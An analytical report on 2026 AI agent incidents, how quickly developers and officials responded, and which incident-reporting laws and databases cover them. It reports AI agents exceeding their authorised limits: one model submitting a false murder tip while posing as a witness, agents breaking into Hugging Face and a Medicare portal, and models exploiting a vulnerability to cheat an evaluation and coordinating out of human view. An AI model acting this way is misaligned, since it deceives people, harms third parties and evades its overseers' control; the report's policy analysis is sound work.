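On the night of 18 July, an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted an invented tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. It posed as a person who might have seen someone near the scene. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) notes that the instructions had not ruled out filling in forms.

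The Philadelphia police's system marked a fake murder tip from an Anthropic AI model as spam, and it never reached a detective. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. They met the next day, and the public learned of the tip on 9 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said their safeguards did not make the episode any less serious, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

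The same review uncovered the false visa applications. Curi and colleagues date one of them to May and the other 19 to August. Anthropic told the State Department on 8 October, and the White House demanded immediate disclosure the next day. About a week later, the White House task force put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published their voluntary guidelines on incidents. It probably helped that the task force already existed. The administration had set it up only days before Anthropic got in touch, and had signed an accord with the leading developers in late September.

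### The intervals side by side

All figures below are in days. A range means the source gives only the month or part of the month, and a dash means the interval lacks a firm start or end date.

| Case | Event to developer noticing | Noticing to telling those affected | Event to public knowledge | Public knowledge to official action | Public knowledge to a specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
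| Setzer and Character.AI (February 2024) | – | family knew first | 237 | 51 (Texas) | 356 to signature, 436 to taking effect |
| Grok images (December 2025) | about 7 at most | images were public | 0 | 5 (France, India) | 40 (UK offence, passed earlier) |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face (July 2026) | warning signs seen in late May | – | 20 at most | 132 at most (EU) | none yet |
| OpenAI and Medicare portal (June 2026) | 54 at most | at least 29 | 97 | 0 (Australia) | none yet; bill planned for 2027 |
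| Google and three companies (May 2026) | 51–91 | – | 110–140 | – | none yet |
| Anthropic and three organisations (earliest April 2026) | 85–114 | 3 | 91–120 | – | none yet |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia police (July 2026) | 72 | 9 | 83 | 0 (White House) | none yet |
| Anthropic and visa forms (earliest May 2026) | 113–152 | 8–17 | 131–161 | 0 (White House) | none yet |

"None yet" means no binding rule by early December 2026. The White House's demand doesn't count because it came with no stated penalty. The EU figure is an upper limit taken from an article for a Washington think tank, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). *AI Goes Off Script* reported on 30 November that the European AI Office had found OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in is disputed.

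### Where the time went

In most of the agent cases, detection took longer than any other stage. It took 72 of the 83 days in Philadelphia, about 54 of the 97 in Australia, and all but the last six days in Anthropic's earliest incident.

The affected organisations did no better. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police both learned what had happened from the developer. Ordinary defences did limit some of the damage. The police spam filter was one, and another was a public software registry's security system, which automatically removed a harmful package that one of Anthropic's models had published. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. Existing defences against spam and malware therefore worked reasonably well against AI systems. But they didn't identify the sender as an AI system, and once a filter has discarded a message, people have less reason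 to ask where it came from.

The evidence for novelty is also strongest in detection. Incidents from April, May and June went undiscovered in three companies' records until OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI itself then found them within about three weeks. Anthropic took two days to start looking and one more to find all three cases. The records had been there for months, so the delay was mainly because the companies hadn't thought to search them. Casar concluded more harshly that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

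However, a precedent seems to speed up detection mainly in the area where the first case occurred. Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests. The model that wrote to the Philadelphia police was doing routine web tasks, and it sent the tip five days before that review began. Anthropic took another two months to find the tip.

Lack of precedent does not seem to explain slow disclosure, because developers did not become quicker at telling people about later incidents. Anthropic took three days to notify the affected organisations in July. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to notify Australia, and Anthropic took nine days in Philadelphia.

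Google and Anthropic both had incidents in tests run by Irregular, which attributed them to the same security issues, and both companies knew by the end of July. Anthropic told the public six days after finding its cases, while Google took seven or eight weeks and did so only after a newspaper inquired. The problem was no newer to Google than to Anthropic, and by August Google could have followed Anthropic's example, so the gap looks like a difference in policy. Google may have sincerely thought its incidents less serious, because its model reportedly stopped once it recognised that the companies were real, while one of Anthropic's did not. But letting a company decide for itself what is serious enough to publish creates an incentive problem that further precedents will not necessarily solve.

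Official delay was a smaller part of the total in Australia, about 14 days of the 97. It was still avoidable, since OpenAI could have telephoned and the agency could have replied sooner. Checking an inbox once a day is sensible for tips from hobbyists, but not for a message from a company whose agent has broken into a government system.

The harm in the Grok case was easy to detect because the images appeared in public. In the Character.AI chatbot case, the family knew of the death at once, but the wider public did not hear of it for eight months. Lawmaking then took longer than any other stage, though one state legislature needed less than nine months to get from a bill to a signature.

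### Why some responses were faster

Regulators responded to Grok within days, possibly because the public was outraged, the victims were identifiable, and existing laws applied.

An identifiable victim doesn't seem to be enough to bring a quick response. Setzer was publicly identified and his mother was willing to speak in public, but binding rules still took almost two years from his death. In the agent cases, the speed of the response may have depended on who the victim was. The same-day reactions came where agents had misused government systems: those of Medicare in Australia, and of the State Department and a city police force in the United States. The three companies whose systems Gemini entered remain unnamed in most accounts, and no comparable official reaction followed Google's confirmation. Governments can act on harm to themselves without waiting for a complaint, and ministers presumably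 find it embarrassing not to.

Existing law is a better-supported explanation for quick responses. Ofcom could open an investigation into X because the Online Safety Act already gave it power over illegal content on social networks, and the European Commission had similar powers under its own rules for large platforms. Italy's action against Replika also fits this explanation. There was little public outrage and no reported death, but the regulator had a general power and an official willing to use it.

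Having a law in place may not be enough for a quick response. The EU's AI Act already required reports of serious incidents when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, and OpenAI did send the AI Office a report. But the Commission's power to enforce that part of the Act began only on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI's public disclosure, so officials were using it for the first time. They may also have doubted whether the Act covered the event. In the Grok case, by contrast, they had been enforcing the relevant rules for more than two years.

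Outrage is the hardest of the three to assess, because it tends to come with visibility. Millions of people could see what Grok was producing, and journalists could test it themselves in minutes, but nobody outside OpenAI could have seen its agent in the Medicare portal. Outrage also doesn't fully explain the timing, because people were already complaining about Grok in May 2025, when the same laws were in force. By January, the volume had grown so much that politicians could not avoid the story.

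My best reading of the evidence would put existing powers ahead of outrage, with outrage deciding when officials use them.

### How little these cases can prove

Three explanations can be present or absent in eight combinations, but there are only three groups of cases, and all three explanations were present in the fastest group. Reading the cases more closely therefore cannot separate the effects of the explanations. That would require a reasonable number of cases in which, for example, the law was clear but there was no outrage. Italy's action against Replika is a single example.

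The table's eight rows also contain much less information than eight independent cases would. One OpenAI announcement prompted the searches that uncovered at least three of the other incidents. Google's and Anthropic's July cases also involved the same faulty test setup. Without OpenAI's announcement, several of these intervals might be much longer, or nobody might know about the incidents.

The table includes only incidents that someone has found and made public, and adding more cases of the same kind would not remove this bias. Undiscovered incidents have no detection date, so the true average time to detection must be longer than the average for known cases, by an amount nobody can calculate. Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits, and said the company had not answered. Without that figure for each developer, it is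 impossible to tell whether the known incidents are most of the total or a small fraction of it.

The cases also vary greatly in severity. It would be odd to expect the same urgency over a discarded police tip as over the death of a child, so a difference in response time between the two is, by itself, weak evidence about institutions. A fast response also isn't necessarily an effective one. California took almost a year, but people can enforce its law in court, unlike the White House's next-day demand.

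## Which AI incidents must be reported by law?

Several laws require AI companies to report incidents to a public authority, but they covered very few incidents in 2026. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout by an AI agent had clearly met the reporting threshold in the American state laws by the end of November. Lawyers disagree about whether any had met the European threshold. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators.

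A reporting law must specify who reports, to whom, how soon, the penalty for not reporting, and how much the public can see. The most important choice is the reporting trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable, because the rest of the law applies only to events that meet it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, and both depend on its definition of a "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that companies trying to set up reporting procedures have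 complained about the confusion.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, meaning AI used in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, or as a safety component in regulated products. As Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains, these providers must notify national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety. A provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. A provider that lacks some facts can file an incomplete report and add to it later.

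The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the date Article 73 would start to apply. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive areas and August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its date apparently did not change. But the postponed rules include the criteria for deciding which systems are high-risk, so providers will probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

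Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It covers the most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this group. The central duty, as quoted in the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, is to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and where appropriate to national authorities. According to act legal, the Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

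The AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) sets deadlines for a first report. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms.

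### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" principle that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to the state. The state trusts large developers to write their own safety frameworks, on the theory that they know their models best, but they must publish the frameworks and follow them. For verification, the state relies on incident reports, regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models used internally, a ban on materially false statements, and whistleblower protections.

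The reporting duty falls on every frontier developer, which in SB 53 means anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started to. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- **Weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
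- **Catastrophe:** harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

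A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model taking one of a few listed actions, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

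If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so a near miss that fits none of the four descriptions has no reporting deadline, however frightening it was.

The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause. Members of the public can't obtain the reports under California's public records law. Each year from January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary.

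New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. They use essentially the same definition but shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. In New York, reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois developers report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, and the largest will also need annual independent audits from 2028.

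The 72-hour period also starts earlier than California's 15-day period. It can start as soon as a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. California's period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which a company could take to mean the end of its investigation. OpenAI delayed its report on the Medicare portal because it wanted to finish investigating. The New York and Illinois wording would not excuse such a delay for a qualifying incident, though the Medicare breach almost certainly would not have qualified.

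| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Regular summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk systems | national market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days | set by each country | none required |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | none required |
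| California SB 53 | frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | $1 million per violation | yearly from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | frontier developers | office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | yearly from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | frontier developers | emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | yearly from 2029 |

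A company with a worldwide turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million under Article 55, but no more than $1 million for failing to report an incident in California. In all three states, the penalty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the attorney general can't seek this penalty if they don't.

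### The federal government's guidance

No federal law clearly requires an AI company to report a breakout. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary, but their definition of a control incident is much wider than anything in the state laws. It covers significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. These can occur during development, evaluation or ordinary use, and they count even if nobody is hurt, no outside party is affected and no hacking is involved. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery or makes a financial transaction without authority. The practices also cover control near misses.

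The agencies' three reporting steps are to coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government, and share information publicly. Google decided not to announce the Gemini intrusions until a newspaper asked about them. That would be hard to reconcile with the third step, although the agencies say some practices may depend on an incident's severity.

The White House task force is working on a firmer process, which companies would use to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, is designing it, according to Hoefer. It isn't clear what would make reporting binding. Congress could pass a statute, or federal agencies could require reporting in their contracts with AI companies.

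California could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable, but only against developers that choose to follow it. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if it is at least as strict. If a developer declares that it will follow the federal document instead, failing to do so violates SB 53. New York has a similar provision. Illinois does too, but it accepts only a federal scheme that also requires independent audits.

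### Other countries, and older reporting laws

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. This threshold is far lower than California's, but the requirement is mainly meant to control content, so it might not cover a loss of control that produced no illegal content. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties.

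Some older laws only partly fill the gap, because they mostly put the duty to report on the organisation whose data or systems were breached, and in the agent cases that was usually the victim. Under the EU's data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours after learning of a breach of personal data to notify the regulator. China requires network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within hours. But Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach didn't know that anyone had got in, so they had nothing to report until the AI company told them.

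### The Hugging Face breach under American law

The best test of these rules so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

SB 53's weights trigger and loss-of-control trigger both require a death or an injury, and there is no report of anyone being hurt. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but that alone does not meet the loss-of-control trigger.

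The agents' conduct fits the catastrophe trigger fairly well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But "materialization of a catastrophic risk" most naturally means that harm on the order of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage has actually occurred, and the breach caused far less.

The remaining trigger, deception, is the only one that requires no actual harm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the models exploited a security vulnerability, reportedly to find information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later revealed that the models had worked together through message boards without human involvement. A lawyer for the state could argue that this was a deceptive way around OpenAI's monitoring.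 OpenAI's lawyer could reply that exploiting a vulnerability is not deception, and that a break-in at one company does not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI might also point out that all this happened during an evaluation. That defence seems weaker, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and this one tested hacking ability. But the state would need to establish every element of the trigger, so OpenAI would win by defeating any one of them.

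The result would have been the same in New York and Illinois if their laws had been in force, since they use the same four triggers. But under the federal definition, the breach was a control incident on almost any reading, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had told them to take and broke through the limits OpenAI had set. That definition carries no duty to report, and the state laws, which do impose one, define incidents in a way that leaves this breach out.

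### The same breach under EU law

OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, though future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta write that the definition of a serious incident arguably did not cover it, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. They link to Bastians and Herbosch in support, even though Bastians and Herbosch concluded that this breach was reportable.

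The words "directly or indirectly" support the case for a duty to report, because they make the definition wider than a list of injuries suggests. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so an intrusion that exposed personal data might qualify on that ground alone. If an agent compromised a company's servers, the company could also claim serious harm to its property. The Commission has stated in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code of Practice sets a separate deadline for reporting them.

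However, Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance isn't binding. It is also debatable whether "cybersecurity breach" here includes a model's attack on someone else's systems, or only an attack on the model and the company that runs it.

Another objection is that the Act may not apply to testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers it. The Act does exclude research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the objection is stronger for an unreleased model than for one already on sale. However, the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the Act's preamble refers to serious incidents that the "development or use" of a model may cause. If the exemption still covered a test after the agent had escaped from it, the rules would stop applying once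 the test became dangerous to other people. A court would probably hesitate to read the Act that way, but none has ruled on the question yet.

The AI Office has meanwhile proceeded without settling that question. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said such requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was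 still questioning the two companies in late November.

The AI Office can request information to check whether a company is following the rules for powerful models, whether or not an event was a "serious incident". But officials have to know about an event before they can ask about it, and a company may not tell them if it thinks the event falls below the threshold. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes a later example, known as the RubyGems incident after a service that distributes software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

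### What harm-based triggers miss

If a law requires a report only after death or catastrophe, regulators learn about a dangerous flaw only after it has done the damage they wanted to prevent. The same flaw will usually have caused harmless incidents first. Suppose each escape by an AI agent had a one in a hundred chance of injuring somebody. If only injuries had to be reported, regulators would receive their first report, on average, at about the hundredth escape.

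The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting under Article 73 as "an early warning system" for harmful patterns. That description is reasonable for harms that are common and individually limited, but poor where the first reportable event could itself be a disaster. If a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, for example, the first few reports may protect thousands of later applicants.

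California may not require an AI incident to be reported even if someone dies. Sewell Setzer died after months of conversation with a chatbot that was apparently working much as its developer intended, so it would be difficult to call the case a loss of control. The model may also have been too small to count as a frontier model. Under the EU's definition, a death would be a serious incident if a sufficiently powerful model indirectly led to it, but someone would have to establish the causal link.

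### How the triggers became so narrow

SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have covered more incidents. The bill, which California's legislators considered in 2024, would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's technical controls. The Hugging Face breach would probably have had to be reported.

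Pho recalls that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over SB 1047, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which followed, was "much narrower than its predecessor" and took "a very light-touch approach", according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 1047's stricter provisions, such as mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board, as politically rejected. Wiener now says Newsom should have gone with the original draft.

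Much the same happened in New York. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 had a wide trigger similar to SB 1047's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* recounts that Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. The compromise dropped the wide trigger and adopted much of California's wording, but kept several of New York's own provisions, including the 72-hour deadline.

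Lobbying is only part of the explanation, because a broad trigger also has drawbacks. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs. If one run in a hundred had involved a minor overstep (again an invented figure), a rule covering every overstep would have produced about 1,400 reports from one company's cybersecurity tests. Officials would have to read them all and might well miss the important one. The states also wanted to limit the burden on small firms, which is why SB 53's findings mention avoiding burdens on companies behind the frontier.

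Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on broader grounds. It argues that requiring disclosure, rather than imposing technical requirements or approval before release, leaves room for experiment and lets the state build rules around demonstrated risks. The reports would give policymakers the information they need to refine the law. This is a good argument for requiring incident reports, but a weaker one for limiting which incidents must be reported. If the year's most prominent agent break-in did not qualify, the first official summary in January 2027 may contain very little, and legislators could mistake a lack of reports for a lack of problems.

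SB 53's provision for keeping the law up to date is also of limited help. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "critical safety incident". In New York and Illinois, officials can recommend changes to any part of the law, but their first reports aren't due until 2028 and 2029.

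The "verify" half of the design is also difficult because a developer makes the first judgement about whether an event qualifies, and outsiders rarely have the logs they would need to dispute it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Members of the public can also submit incident reports, but the Office of Emergency Services has to review only those from developers. Singer and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to the law, also say that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

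### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to make developers watch new models during training and evaluation for signs of serious trouble, such as a model hacking into other systems or reading confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

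Darren Kimura, a technology executive, suggested to Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors could struggle to absorb the cost. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused expensive delays to its research. The request may also have helped OpenAI's public image just after its models had hacked somebody.

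The suspicion is fair, but how serious it is depends on how legislators write the amendment. If they applied the new duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as they did with SB 53's framework requirements and penalties, most of the cost would fall on OpenAI and its largest rivals. Imposing the same monitoring on every frontier developer would be more worrying.

OpenAI's motives also have little bearing on whether the change is good. Monitoring during training and evaluation would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face breach happened, and might help developers find break-ins sooner than the companies did in 2026. But unless California also changes what counts as a critical safety incident, a company could detect a break-in promptly and still have no duty under SB 53 to tell the state.

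## What do public records of AI incidents show, and what do they miss?

The law requires few reports of AI incidents, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from public records, which draw mostly on news coverage. The main records are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), the AIAAIC Repository and MIT's AI Incident Tracker.

### How the records are made

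In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he started the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating the same mistakes and nobody had a shared record of them. Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, and human editors check them and group those about the same event. Mengesha and colleagues report that by spring 2026 the database held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit stories they happen to read rather than search for cases.

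The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then label each AI-related event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The system adds articles to an event for only four days. Later articles will probably become a separate entry, so a lawsuit over a death can appear as a second incident.

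In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By early December, the OECD's *AIM* page showed about 19,672 incidents and hazards combined. This is far more than the AI Incident Database has, but many of the entries are not what most people would call incidents. One recent entry lists an investor's warning that AI could cause human extinction as a hazard. Another does the same for a $10 million fund set up by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance to prepare for AI attacks on encryption. Two entries a day apart report warnings by the head of MI6 and may well describe the same speech, although they spell her name differently. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, but the monitor also includes as an incident a romance scam in Taiwan that bank staff stopped before the victim lost any money.

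The total number of entries can also fall. The OECD page showed about 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September, presumably because someone had merged or removed entries. Subtracting an earlier total from a later one therefore doesn't give the number of new cases.

The AIAAIC Repository takes submissions from the public and covers controversies as well as incidents. Its definition requires that an event "becomes public", so it excludes incidents that companies keep secret.

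MIT's tracker takes its cases from the AI Incident Database. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models sort the database's reports under five classification schemes, and a pilot study that compared eight models with expert reviewers. Because the tracker and the database use the same reports, finding the same trend in both doesn't confirm it. The OECD's monitor isn't fully independent of them either, since it probably draws on many of the same news stories.

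### What the counts show

The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. Stanford University's AI Index, as cited by the website Globaia, counted fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, put the growth at 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new entries for May to July 2026, up from 101 for August to October 2025 and just under 110 in each of the two quarters in between.

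These quarterly figures count incidents by the date editors added them, which may be years after the event. For example, one of the 148 entries concerns a wrongful arrest in June 2021, in which police allegedly relied on facial recognition. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that annual totals for past years also change. The most recent year will therefore tend to look too low at first, and an apparent fall may disappear as editors add incidents from older reports.

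According to the OECD's page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The number of incidents could still be rising, and a smaller share doesn't mean that fewer people are being harmed. If companies launch twice as many products and journalists write about all of them, the share falls even though just as many people are hurt. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has a similar limitation. It sorts cases into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, so the share for health harms could fall as the share for deepfakes rose, even if both were increasing.

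### Why raw counts mislead

Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw incident counts. Analysts count different things under the same name, can't tell a more harmful system from a more widely used one, and treat missing data as a sign that no harm occurred. The totals also depend heavily on how many cases people report.

An invented example shows how much the second and fourth problems matter:

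| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 5 million |
| Reports | 40 | 10 |
| Reports per million users | 0.4 | 2 |
| Share of incidents reported | 10% | 50% |
| Actual incidents | 400 | 20 |
| Actual incidents per million users | 4 | 4 |

Suppose AI system A has four times as many reported incidents as system B, but B has five times as many per user. The true rate is the number of reports divided by the share of incidents reported, then divided by the number of users. If people report 10% of A's incidents and 50% of B's, the two systems are equally dangerous. Reporting could differ this much if B were a tool for hospitals, which log faults, and A were a free app whose users just close it when something goes wrong. If people reported only 5% of A's incidents, A would be twice as dangerous as B.

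The number of people who use an AI system is sometimes public, but the share of its incidents that get reported rarely is. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) suggests keeping a database of AI systems before anything goes wrong. That would show which systems are in use, but not how many people each one reaches. Robotaxis are a partial exception, because American regulators require crash reports and the operator Waymo publishes the miles its cars have driven.

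Mengesha and colleagues propose asking a much narrower question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately and compares two periods. If the plausible range for either figure spans more than two orders of magnitude, the analyst should decline to answer. They favour trends over totals because a steady reporting bias cancels out when periods are compared. If people report one case in ten in both years, twice as many reports means twice as much harm. But if press interest doubles the share of cases reported, reports double even though harm stays the same. Assuming steady reporting would be risky for 2026, when a few break-ins by AI agents made incidents front-page news.

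The OECD's AI incident monitor had eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 on harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. Researchers then removed duplicates and general stories, which left one victim for 2024 and four for 2025.

The US totals are estimates based on the percentages OpenAI had published, the number of weekly ChatGPT users, the share of those users in the United States, and each chatbot's share of web traffic. By these estimates, harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%.

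This usefully corrects the nearly tenfold rise in the monitor, but the numbers are rough. The researchers' model gave a 59% chance that the situation was improving in this sense and a 10% chance that it was getting worse, and left the rest unclassified. They applied OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, even though OpenAI's share of users fell over the period. OpenAI also measured how often its models responded badly in conversations it called challenging, so the harmful share in ordinary ones may be lower. The finding that conversations became safer rests largely on one company's assessment of its own product, and it could hide worse results among teenagers on companion apps.

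### Which harms never reach the records

An incident has to pass six stages to enter a database. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise AI as a cause, keep a record and pass it to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition. Losses compound across the stages, so if 70% (an invented figure) of the cases reaching each stage passed it, the database would contain about 12% of all cases.

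News editors prefer sudden, unusual events, so coverage of a harm can fall as it becomes routine, even while the harm grows. The first case of a chatbot encouraging a suicide is a major story, but the fiftieth may not be reported.

Mengesha and colleagues note that the databases also over-represent dramatic events reported in English. Atherton saw reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's 2026 election and searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Such clusters do suggest how many cases a similar search might find in other countries.

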